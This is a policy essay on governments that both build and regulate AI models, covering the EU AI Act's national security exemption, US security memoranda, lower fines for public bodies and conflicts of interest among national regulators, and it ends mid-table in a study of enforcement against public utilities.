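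In a scenario from Wasil and colleagues' paper, a company's evaluations reveal dangerous capabilities in a model, and its staff are unsure whether their safeguards are good enough. They use the model internally anyway because they fear that a less careful competitor will otherwise overtake them. A single public project would have no domestic competitor to fear. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay that warns against centralised power, accepts that many separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

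But governments have other motives for haste. They compete for prestige and military advantage, and their laboratories compete for budgets. When a reporter asked President Trump on 13 September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down or face stricter rules, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly put nuclear weapons ahead of civilian electricity, according to OODA Loop, which opposes nationalising AI. One contributor to the online discussion *Should we nationalize AI development* grants that a government has more reason than a company to prevent harm to its own population, but doubts that this would make it cautious, since the US government's most prominent message about AI is that it wants to stay ahead of China.

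A regulator can still want its industry to do well when profit is removed. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance is always under some pressure to protect the companies it regulates. Schneier and Sanders themselves see a version of this danger in an earlier essay, *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), where they suggest that AI companies would accept giving the government shares because they expect to get back more in favourable policy. The government could be even more tempted to protect its investment under full ownership than under part-ownership.

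Competition also has some benefits. Forethought notes that rival developers have reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research, if only to look more responsible. A single public project would lose those critics. And if a model is dangerous because nobody knows how to control it, rather than because developers are racing, a change of owner helps only if the new owner uses the extra time to learn how to control it.

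### Answering to voters

Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Schneier and Sanders expect Congress to oversee public laboratories more rigorously than venture capitalists oversee private ones. OpenAI also says no single company should decide how fast AI develops. It wants democratic governments to set the rules but does not ask them to take over the laboratories.

This argument conflicts with the argument from classified knowledge. The more a government body's special value depends on secrets, the less voters can learn about how well it does its job. Grogan expects a classified branch of AI to diverge permanently from the commercial one and to develop capabilities that the public cannot "see, measure, or govern". Voters could not punish a decision to ignore a warning they had never heard of, although they could still punish a disaster that became public.

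Elected control also depends on who wins the election. Nighohossian, in *The government has no business in AI*, points to the influence Trump gained across the US government in the first year of his second term, and expects a government-run AI to be open to the same influence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, fears nationalisation under leaders like Trump and Vladimir Putin, according to the essay that Tanglao quotes. A law could guard against this by giving the project an independent board and publication duties. But Forethought observes that such checks are a matter of policy, so they are easier to abandon than competition between companies. A single project would also leave fewer outsiders with the skill to notice if the checks were abandoned.

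### Finding hazards and acting on them

The case for combining the two roles depends on the factual claim that builders inside government find more hazards than a separate regulator would, and act on more of them. The two parts of this claim need different tests. To test the first, an outside group could plant 50 known faults in a model and give the builders and a separate evaluator the same access and the same amount of time to find them. If the builders found 40 and the evaluator found 30, that would support the argument from expertise.

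Planted faults can't test the second part, because the builders lose nothing by acting on them. That test needs records of real cases in which a minister had promised a launch date or a rival state was catching up. If the builders found 40 faults but delayed or changed their models for only 15, while the separate regulator found 30 and forced changes for 25, the regulator would have prevented more harm despite having less expertise. Supporters would need to show how many faults each body found and how many it acted on. The US Department of Energy, which builds AI models and helps to test them, is an obvious place to look.

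## The case for exempting military and national security AI, and how far the EU exemption reaches

A defence ministry that builds a model for its own use usually also decides how to test it, when it is ready and whom to tell about its faults. Supporters of an exemption accept this because they prefer internal oversight to civilian AI law. The European Union included much of this view in its AI Act, the general AI law it adopted in 2024.

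### Reasons for an exemption

European supporters of the exemption start with Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The member states gave the EU power to regulate the single market, including toys, cars and chatbots, but kept control of their intelligence agencies and armed forces. An EU official who could order an intelligence agency to switch off a model would take some of that control.

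Supporters also hold that the law of war suits weapons better than product law does. Product-safety law is meant to prevent injury, but an army buys weapons to hurt some people and spare others. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Technical paperwork cannot settle whether a particular strike meets those rules. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the Act's articles, relies on this reasoning and calls international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. For national security, it cites the Treaty and the "operational needs" of the work.

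Those needs include secrecy. Civilian AI law requires developers to record how they trained a system and where it fails. If the system identifies tanks in drone footage, an enemy who obtained that record could use it to hide tanks. Each inspector who holds the record makes a leak more likely.

Defence AI that is exempt from civilian law is still subject to other rules. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, who says that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory".

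These arguments support exemption to different degrees. The Treaty argument concerns whether the EU or its member states may regulate, so a member state could accept it completely and still pass a national law that puts its army's models under an independent inspector. The law of war governs the use of force in armed conflict, so it offers little guidance on the many national security models that have nothing to do with weapons, such as one that sorts through citizens' messages. Secrecy is the strongest argument, but it mainly supports vetting the inspectors and limiting what they publish. To justify purely internal oversight, supporters must also show that no outsider can safely hold the secrets. The history of secret nuclear and biological programmes can help to test that claim.

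### What the exemption covers

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems insofar as they are sold, supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". EU lawmakers amended Article 2 in 2026 but left this paragraph unchanged.

The word "exclusively" means that a system with even one civilian purpose loses the exemption. A company that supplies one system to both the army and the police must make it comply with the Act, but the army's military use of it stays exempt. The words "in so far" also limit the exemption by tying it to each use of a system, so police use of the same software is still regulated.

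The exemption also applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so it depends on the purpose for which the AI is used. It covers a private contractor that runs an intelligence system for a ministry, but probably not a defence ministry that uses AI to sort job applications from civilian clerks. A model is therefore not exempt under this paragraph merely because a government built it.

The harder question is who decides what counts as a military or national security purpose. While the Act was still a draft, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-society group, pointed out in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* that the EU Treaty's provisions on foreign and security policy never define "military purposes". It asked whether soldiers who scan faces during a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission would be acting for such a purpose. In practice, the ministry that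 wants the exemption will often be the first to decide whether it applies. The Commission and national authorities are supposed to keep the exemption narrow, but Plixavra Vogiatzoglou warns in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that countries may differ greatly in how they do so.

### One model from the army to the public

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before anyone places an AI system or model on the market or puts it into service. The Act therefore does not apply while a company is training a general-purpose model that a defence ministry has paid for. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so if the ministry tested the model on a town's street cameras, it would have to rely on the military exemption instead.

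The ministry then builds the model into a system that searches drone footage and intercepted messages, and uses the system only for defence. The Act does not apply to this system, even if the contractor's staff operate it.

Two years later the ministry lends the system to the police for a month to trace suspects in a fraud case. The Act now applies to the police's use of the system, while the ministry's own use stays exempt. According to the recital, even temporary use for law enforcement brings a military system within the Act, and whoever uses it for the new purpose should ensure it complies. The police force is therefore responsible for a system whose training data it may never have seen. Whether the force could be fined is a separate question.

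Aljosa Ajanovic of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, told Besliu that this check comes too late for regulators to fully examine how the developers collected the data or what assumptions they built in. Although the rule makes compliance a legal condition of civilian use, regulators will still lack any records that nobody kept.

Finally, the ministry releases the model to the public under its own name, and the Act applies again, this time to the model itself. Article 2 covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and a provider can be a public authority that has a model developed for it, even if it releases the model for free. The army can keep using its own system for defence without coming under the Act.

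A supplier can try to avoid this sequence by making separate products. MRU's *EPMwDC Case, Comparative, and Content analysis*, a 2026 report from a Lithuanian university project, describes a hypothetical start-up whose software detects cameras pointed at computer screens. It sells one version to banks and another to the defence ministry. The military version is exempt, but if the company also marketed the civilian version to police, the full Act would apply to that version. Splitting a frontier model would be much harder, because the cost lies in training the model and both customers want the same capabilities. Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will profit from building systems purely for national security.

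### A defence model that never reaches the market

The military exemption in the EU AI Act covers AI "systems", but the Act also has separate rules for general-purpose "models". A model is the trained network, and a system is a working product built on it. The Act's research exemptions cover "AI systems or AI models", so the absence of "models" from the military exemption could mean that it doesn't cover them.

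A 2021 compromise text reproduced by ECNL limited both the military and research exemptions to AI systems. By the time the Act passed, its drafters had added models to the research exemptions but not to the military one. A strict reader could conclude that they meant to keep defence models subject to the Act. It is just as possible that nobody went back to update a politically sensitive paragraph.

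If the ministry trains a model itself and keeps it, the omission may make no difference. Article 2 covers providers of models only when they place a model on the market, which means making it available on the EU market for the first time. A model that stays on the ministry's own computers may not meet that definition. However, the Act's Recital 97 treats a provider's own model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Taken literally, this would apply the Act to a model inside a military system even though the system itself is exempt.

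The question is more pressing when a company trains the model and sells it to the ministry, since even a sale to one customer may count as making the model available. The company would then seem to owe the duties of a model provider, even though the system the ministry builds on it is exempt. Its best defence is the opening sentence of Article 2(3), which is not limited to systems. Under that sentence, the Act shall not "in any event" affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity they entrust with the work. A court would probably accept this defence, because it would be strange to exempt a targeting system but require the company to document the underlying model for a civilian regulator. Some doubt remains because the sentence mentions only national security, while the exemption for systems also names military and defence purposes.

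The EU AI Act's research exemptions would not fully cover military AI. Article 2(6) covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, so it might exempt a national laboratory's chemistry model but not a model that an army uses in operations. Article 2(8) leaves a secret model's training outside the Act, but only until the model enters service or reaches the market. Hastings-Woodhouse warned that some of the worst dangers could arise before then.

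### The EU Court and national security

Some lawyers doubt that the exemption fits the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. The main ruling, *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), concerned governments that made telecoms and internet companies keep data on their customers. The governments argued that EU law did not apply because the purpose was national security. In a passage quoted by ECNL, the Court rejected this argument and held that the "mere fact" that a measure protects national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable".

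Vogiatzoglou reads the ruling as limiting the national security exception to purely governmental activity, with no private company involved. The AI Act's exemption expressly includes private companies, so she argues that it contradicts the case law. She also argues that the case law ranks above the Act, so a future judgment could narrow the exemption to match.

The conflict may be less direct than that. In 2020, governments were trying to escape EU data rules that already applied to the companies. In the AI Act, the EU's own lawmakers chose not to extend a new law to certain uses, and the Treaty may not require them to regulate everything it allows them to regulate. But the Court has long read security exceptions narrowly. If a case does arrive, the Court seems more likely to interpret "exclusively" strictly than to strike the paragraph down.

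Such a case could also depend on where national security ends. The Court defines it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. Public security, which EU law does regulate, has a very similar definition. The Court separates the two by the seriousness and specific circumstances of the threat. A judge can apply that test after the event, but Vogiatzoglou observes that a supplier cannot apply it when putting a system on the market. If the police in the earlier example had borrowed the ministry's system to look for a suspected bomber, both sides would have had a reasonable argument.

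Civil-society groups wanted a much narrower exemption. The Commission's original proposal exempted only military AI, and the member states then added national security. Seven organisations, including EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, endorsed ECNL's alternative, which would have limited the military exemption to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy and kept EU law in force for national security uses wherever it already applied. They feared that governments would invoke security to revive practices that the Act bans. Their main example was NSO Group's Pegasus spyware, which was nominally offered for national security but which governments allegedly also used, and abused, in ordinary law enforcement. The final text would not exempt such police use, but someone outside the agency would have to discover it before the Act could be enforced.

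EU data protection law fills part of the gap left by the AI Act's exemption. Vogiatzoglou argues that this law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply when a security agency's system relies on personal data that internet companies or the police first collected. These rules protect the people whose data a model processes, but they do much less about a model that can plan a cyberattack.

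The EU also has a stake in military AI because its European Defence Fund pays for it. According to Besliu, the fund has put €18 million into FaRADAI, a project on AI for battlefields where data are scarce, and €13.5 million into EU-GUARDIAN, which automates the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. No EU institution has the authority to track the funded systems once the projects end. The Commission therefore finances models and systems that may later be put to civilian use, while it describes the fund as limited to research and development.

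### The Council of Europe's version

The Framework Convention, an AI treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, also lets states leave out their national security activities. But it restates their international obligations to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty's official explanation lists the European Convention on Human Rights among these obligations. That older convention has no general exemption for national security, so Vogiatzoglou finds the new treaty's exemption hard to justify.

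Article 2(3) of the AI Act has no such reminder. The practical difference is small for EU countries, because the human rights convention binds all of them anyway. A person wrongly picked out by a secret system can bring a human rights claim if she learns of the system. But the claim comes after the harm, and it does not require anyone to test the model beforehand.

### What the United States relies on instead

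The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so the rules for its national security AI come mostly from the executive branch itself. President Biden signed the main document, usually called NSM-25, in October 2024. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, notes that it applied mainly to the government rather than to private companies.

A separate framework contained the detailed limits. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes a framework that banned some uses of AI, listed high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. Agencies would have applied these limits to themselves, but the limits were specific enough for an auditor to check.

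On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", a phrase that naturally includes the framework. The new memorandum forbids agencies from using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for obeying the law. It also requires testing, and allows agencies to develop their own AI where commercial products are inadequate. The same chain of command can therefore build, test and use a model. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that nothing in the memorandum replaces the old lists of banned and high-impact uses. The memorandum did order a new governance policy with reporting requirements within 90 days, along with a classified annex, so some of the detail may exist but not be public.

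In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials disagree about how much has changed. Vinh Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, stresses that Biden's approach sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while Trump's brings testing in-house. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, and agrees that human commanders should answer for military AI. But he says this works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances, and he doubts that many people trust this White House to do so. Both accept a large role for the chain of command, but they also want Congress involved.

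Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) calls Directive 3000.09 the Pentagon's primary policy on autonomous weapons. The directive's 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before soldiers receive them. NSPM-11 kept the directive but ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. In July, Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for a limited update and complained that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

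Internal rules can also change without outsiders noticing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026, and that the public learned of it only when Bloomberg obtained the unpublished text. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. That may well be true of current systems, but the disputed passage concerns future ones.

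The department that writes the autonomy rules is also building a larger autonomous force. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered planning for an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a Senate bill would create a similar command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. If the bill passed, the officers responsible for expanding the force would also help judge whether its weapons work, which is a structural conflict of interest.

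The best recent evidence on how well internal oversight works comes from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the auditor's report of 14 October, which drew on a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from four projects said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials from three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

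Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps towards following the principles, which are non-binding guidance. But the low staffing affects every project. The survey is also relevant to the argument from secrecy, because an outside auditor exposed these weaknesses with figures that would not help an enemy defeat a weapon.

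## How civilian AI laws treat models built by public bodies

Outside defence, the EU AI Act gives public bodies much the same duties as companies, and a few heavier ones, but treats them far more leniently when they break the rules. The AI safety laws of California and New York probably do not apply to governments at all, because their drafters had private companies in mind.

### Equal duties, smaller fines

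Under the EU AI Act, a ministry that releases a model to the public is a provider on the same terms as a company. The Act's definition of a provider, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*, includes any "public authority, agency or other body".

Some duties are stricter for the state. Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems, while most private users need not. Older systems intended for public authorities also get a shorter exemption under the amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Hiring software that a company put on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly, but a system of the same age intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody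 changes it.

The EU AI Act's rules on fines are very different for companies and public bodies. *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) lists the maximum fines for companies. Article 100 of the Act sets separate maximums for EU institutions, and Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far its regulators may fine public bodies.

| Breach | Company (whichever is higher) | National public body | EU institution |
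|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Each state decides; none in Germany | €1.5 million |
| Most other duties | €15 million or 3% | Each state decides; none in Germany | €750,000 |
| False or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | Each state decides; none in Germany | No separate ceiling |
| Duties on general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | No special rule | Unclear |

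Under the EU AI Act, a company with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined up to €700 million for a banned practice, more than 460 times the maximum for an EU agency. WilmerHale's *Supervision and Enforcement of the European Union's AI Act* (2024) explains that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces the Act against the EU's own institutions. The fines it could impose under the data protection rules for those institutions were already small. For the more serious category of infringement, they are capped at €50,000 per infringement and €500,000 a year, according to the EDPS's *Administrative fines and sanctions under Regulation (EU) 2018/1725* (2019).

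Lawmakers clearly intended the gap, since they wrote a separate article to create it. Their argument was reasonable, because fining a public institution only moves public money around, and under Article 100 the fine also must not disrupt the institution's work. But this justifies small fines only if the regulator can and will use other sanctions, such as ordering a system off the market.

### What Germany and Spain chose

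Member states had to set their penalty rules by 2 August 2025. In April 2026, Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) compared laws in 19 countries, some adopted and some still proposed.

In July 2026, Germany completed its law implementing the EU AI Act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). The law sets a fine of up to €50,000 for skipping the fundamental rights assessment, but it bars regulators from fining public authorities, even though the EU wrote the assessment duty mainly for public bodies.

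The Federal Network Agency, Germany's main AI regulator, can issue orders to a public body, but it must first notify the body's supervisory authority and let that authority comment. In an emergency, the agency may act without asking for comment, unless the body is a law-enforcement authority. Each of the sixteen federal states decides who supervises its public bodies, so an authority of the same state supervises a state ministry's AI system.

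The tax administration has the most favourable rule. If the Federal Network Agency suspects that a federal tax authority's AI system breaks the Act, it may enforce the Act only with the Federal Finance Ministry's agreement. The agency can set the ministry a deadline, but if it passes without agreement, responsibility for the case moves to the ministry. The ministry could therefore take over a case about its own subordinates by doing nothing. Tax secrecy does not seem to explain this rule, because another clause already requires tax authorities to give the regulator protected data when it shows a need. The transfer is almost certainly deliberate, given how carefully it was drafted.

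Germany was stricter about independence for AI used in law enforcement, border control, justice and elections. The Institut für Europäische Politik's *The AI Act in Germany* (2026) calls the new chamber that oversees these systems a key institutional innovation. The chamber takes no instructions and reports to parliament every year. But its three members are the president and vice-presidents of the Federal Network Agency, so its independence depends on people who also run an agency with other duties. MLex's *German state DPAs slam national law implementing EU AI act* (2025) reports that, while the law was still a bill, Germany's 17 state-level data protection authorities objected to giving the agency oversight of such sensitive sectors and said this weakened the protection of fundamental rights.

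The agency may also advise a public body on whether its system counts as high-risk. The ministry responsible must first agree to cover the costs and staffing, so bodies that the agency might later investigate would be paying for its advice. The agency must publish the main reasons for its advice, so outsiders can check them.

Spain's government took a similar approach to fines in its draft AI law of March 2025. As under Spanish data protection law, the regulator would reprimand a public body and order it to correct the fault instead of fining it.

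### Fining a consortium with no turnover

A public body that is exempt from fines in its own country could still be fined by the European Commission if it releases a general-purpose model. *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, which has no special rules for public bodies like those in Articles 99 and 100, says the Commission may fine the provider of such a model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power took effect on 2 August 2026.

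Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models at 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A publicly funded consortium that gives its model away has no sales, so its cap is €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for the same breach. But €15 million is 40 per cent of the budget of OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium of universities, companies and computing centres that started in 2025 with €37.4 million. Article 101 also requires fines to be proportionate, so the Commission would have to impose less than the maximum for most breaches.

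The Commission would then have to decide whom to fine. The provider is usually the consortium itself or its coordinator, depending on the facts and the contracts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the coordinator is a university, the Commission must also decide whether tuition fees and research grants count as turnover. The 2026 amendments avoid this problem for the daily penalties on certain AI systems by referring to "income or worldwide annual turnover", but they did not add "income" to Article 101.

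The German exemption probably doesn't protect a German ministry that provides a general-purpose model, because it covers only fines under German law and under Article 99. The ministry could therefore face a €15 million fine for its model but none for a high-risk system built on it. This looks accidental, as the drafters seem to have assumed that only companies would provide general-purpose models.

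A fine may matter less to a public provider than the Commission's other powers. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to take safety measures or withdraw a model from the market. A minister who has promised a national model would probably fear a public recall more than a fine taken from the budget.

Many public models will have few duties under the EU's AI Act. The Commission's guidance treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. The guidance also explains the exemptions for models released under free and open-source licences, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). Spain's ALIA-40b, an open model built at the publicly owned Barcelona Supercomputing Center, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion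 fragments of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per fragment, its training took about 2 × 10^24 operations. It is therefore a general-purpose model, but it falls well below 10^25 operations, the threshold at which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and adds duties to evaluate it and reduce its dangers. A private open model of the same size would get the same treatment, even if the rule often favours public projects in practice.

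### The Commission's own double role

The European Commission alone enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. It also funds European models. About €20 million of OpenEuroLLM's budget came from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, and in February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", large computing centres for training frontier models. The AI Office is part of the Commission's digital department, which also runs much of this industrial policy. The office itself employs staff to promote innovation as well as staff to check compliance.

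If OpenEuroLLM broke the rules, officials would have to investigate a project that their own department had helped to fund. Any fine would probably return part of the grant to the EU budget. The EU AI Act does little to reassure outsiders who suspect that officials would favor the project.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 70* requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias", but the requirement doesn't extend to the AI Office. The EU Treaty makes the Commission independent of national governments, which protects the office from a minister in Paris but not from colleagues who want a European champion.

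The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office exclusive authority over most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, along with powers to inspect premises and impose fines. When it finds that such a system breaks the rules, it must publish the decision, with the provider's name and any penalty. Article 101 does not require the Commission to publish fines over models, only to inform a board of member states "as appropriate". A duty to publish would be particularly useful where the Commission had funded the model. Leaving it out looks more like careless drafting than a decision to hide anything.

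The law is even less clear if an EU institution releases its own model. Article 70 makes the EDPS responsible for supervising EU institutions, while Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power over general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments confirm that the EDPS supervises AI systems that EU institutions provide or use, but do not mention the institutions' models. Read strictly, these provisions would have the Commission investigate and fine itself if it released a model. A court would surely look for a way to give the case to the EDPS, but lawmakers could have avoided the problem by adding a sentence about models.

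### How much independence Article 70 demands

Article 70 is also weaker for national regulators than it looks, because it governs how officials use their powers but hardly addresses whom they work for. Unlike the EU's telecoms code, it does not require structural separation, and it lets each country choose its authority according to its "organisational needs". The Act is stricter about the private bodies that certify high-risk systems, which must be independent of both the provider and the operator of the system, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) points out.

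In Spain, the rules allow the official responsible for the success of the national AI model to also head the agency that supervises AI. The Ministry for Digital Transformation funds the model, ALIA, and the supervisory agency, AESIA, is attached to the same ministry. AESIA's statute makes the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, whose department promotes ALIA, the agency's president.

The damage is limited because the European Commission, not AESIA, enforces the rules on the ALIA model itself. The conflict arises when another Spanish public body builds a high-risk system on ALIA, because AESIA might then have to announce that the government's model had failed when a public body used it. Even if AESIA's officials acted with complete integrity, and so satisfied Article 70, the announcement would embarrass their president.

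Italy went further than Spain and wrote both duties, promoting AI and regulating it, into its AI law of September 2025. AgID, the government's digital agency, promotes AI and accredits the bodies that certify it. ACN, the cybersecurity agency, carries out inspections, imposes penalties and promotes AI for cybersecurity. Both agencies answer to the prime minister's office. Italy plainly chose to combine these duties, while Spain's arrangement could be a by-product of how its ministries grew.

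### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Nothing in the law extends "person" to public bodies. California's courts presume that general words like this exclude government agencies if including them would interfere with sovereign powers. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the state's Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" under a law against false claims. A state agency or public university in California that trained a frontier model would have a strong argument that SB 53 did not apply.

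Even if the law did apply, most of its demanding duties would depend on the developer's revenue. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and only they face fines, of up to $1 million per violation. A state laboratory funded by appropriations could argue that it had no revenue, but the University of California could not, because its hospitals alone bring in far more than $500 million a year.

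New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to persons. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 defined persons as individuals, various kinds of company and other nongovernmental organisations, and excluded accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. The university exclusion was obviously intentional, but the word "nongovernmental" is harder to interpret. Lawmakers were responding to a handful of companies and had little reason to think about a state agency training a frontier model.

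That gap has little practical effect for now, since no US state has trained a model of this size. But California and New York have started to pay for computing power. SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and New York funds Empire AI, a shared research centre for its universities. If either project trains a frontier model, the state's own safety law may not cover it.

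### Why a state cannot regulate a federal model

The larger gap is that neither state could apply its law to the federal government. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, and since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) the Supreme Court has held that states may not tax or control federal operations. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), Kentucky tried to make federal facilities obtain state air-pollution permits. The Court ruled against Kentucky because a state may regulate a federal installation only if Congress has clearly authorised it.

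Contractors run Energy Department laboratories such as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. If Livermore trained a frontier model for the department, California could probably not enforce SB 53 against it, even though the company that operates the laboratory is a "person" with well over $500 million in annual revenue. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court said that a federally owned facility performing a federal function keeps its protection from direct state regulation even when a contractor runs it.

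By contrast, an AI company that merely sells its model to a federal agency remains subject to state law. SB 53 applies except where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

Congress can remove federal bodies' immunity from state regulation. After *Hancock*, it amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to make federal facilities follow state permit rules. It has passed no similar law for AI, so federal models are exempt from state safety rules by default. This default follows from an old and deliberate constitutional rule, but Congress has never decided that the rule should cover frontier models.

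### One ministry in South Korea and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, counts state agencies among the "AI business operators" it regulates. Enforcement is the difficulty, because the Ministry of Science and ICT both administers the Act and runs the national model contest. The ministry can fine an operator up to 30 million won (about $20,000), though it has promised a grace period of at least a year. A fine of that size would hardly worry a government agency or a large company, so the ministry's power over funding and reputation matters far more.

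South Korea's evaluator is also close to the builders. The country's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside ETRI, the research institute that later joined one of the competing consortia. For several months, the same organisation both tested models and helped to build one. That conflict ended when ETRI's consortium was eliminated, but the safety institute remained part of ETRI.

India's government also both builds and regulates AI models, but relies less on law. Its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology runs the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of about $1.25 billion approved in 2024 that pays for computing power and supports national models, such as those of the start-up Sarvam. In November 2025, the ministry also published voluntary AI governance guidelines, which advise against a new general AI law for now and list "innovation over restraint" among their seven principles.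 The IndiaAI Mission also includes the country's AI Safety Institute.

Both governments chose to put promotion and oversight under one ministry, and India's guidelines are open about which should usually win.

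## Do regulators enforce less strictly against public bodies?

Lawmakers set the AI Act's low caps on fines for public bodies, so the caps don't show how a regulator behaves when it has the same powers over a ministry as over a company. If the separation view is right, the regulator will be more lenient with the ministry. AI laws are too new to test this properly, since the EU's penalty rules took effect only in August 2025, but regulators of pollution and personal data have policed both public bodies and companies for years.

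### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

The most thorough comparison, *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016), points out that most theories of regulation assume a company that weighs the cost of obeying a rule against the risk of a penalty. Public bodies face different incentives. A private water company can usually pass the price of a new filter on to its customers, but the manager of a city's waterworks has to persuade politicians to find the money. A fine also hurts the city less because its waterworks has no shareholders or competitors, and the regulator cannot credibly threaten to close the waterworks.

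Public bodies can also turn to politicians when they lose a ruling. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power producer, lost a series of rulings over its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption from Congress. A regulator that expects to be overruled has less reason to impose a penalty. The theory therefore predicts that public bodies will break the rules more often and that regulators will punish them less.

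To test whether regulators enforce less strictly against public bodies, Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private facilities that do the same work. For the Clean Air Act, they used data on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11 per cent of the plants and 18 per cent of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used data from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, and 89 per cent of those utilities were public.

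Their models allowed for differences between states and between years, and controlled for a facility's size, its earlier violations, and its county's poverty, income, unemployment and racial make-up. The air models also controlled for past inspections, and the water models for the water's source and the system's age. They used logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the regulator imposed a fine, and negative binomial regression, which suits counts, for the number of water violations in a year.

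| Outcome | Gap for public bodies | Gap as the study words it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any air violation in a year | +1 percentage point | 9% above the average | Yes |
| High-priority air violation | +1 percentage point | 20% above the average | Yes |
| Water: health violations | +0.02 a year | 14% above the average | Yes |
| Water: monitoring violations | +0.18 a year | 29% above the average | Yes |
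| Any sanction for an air violation | Close to zero | 1% less likely | No |
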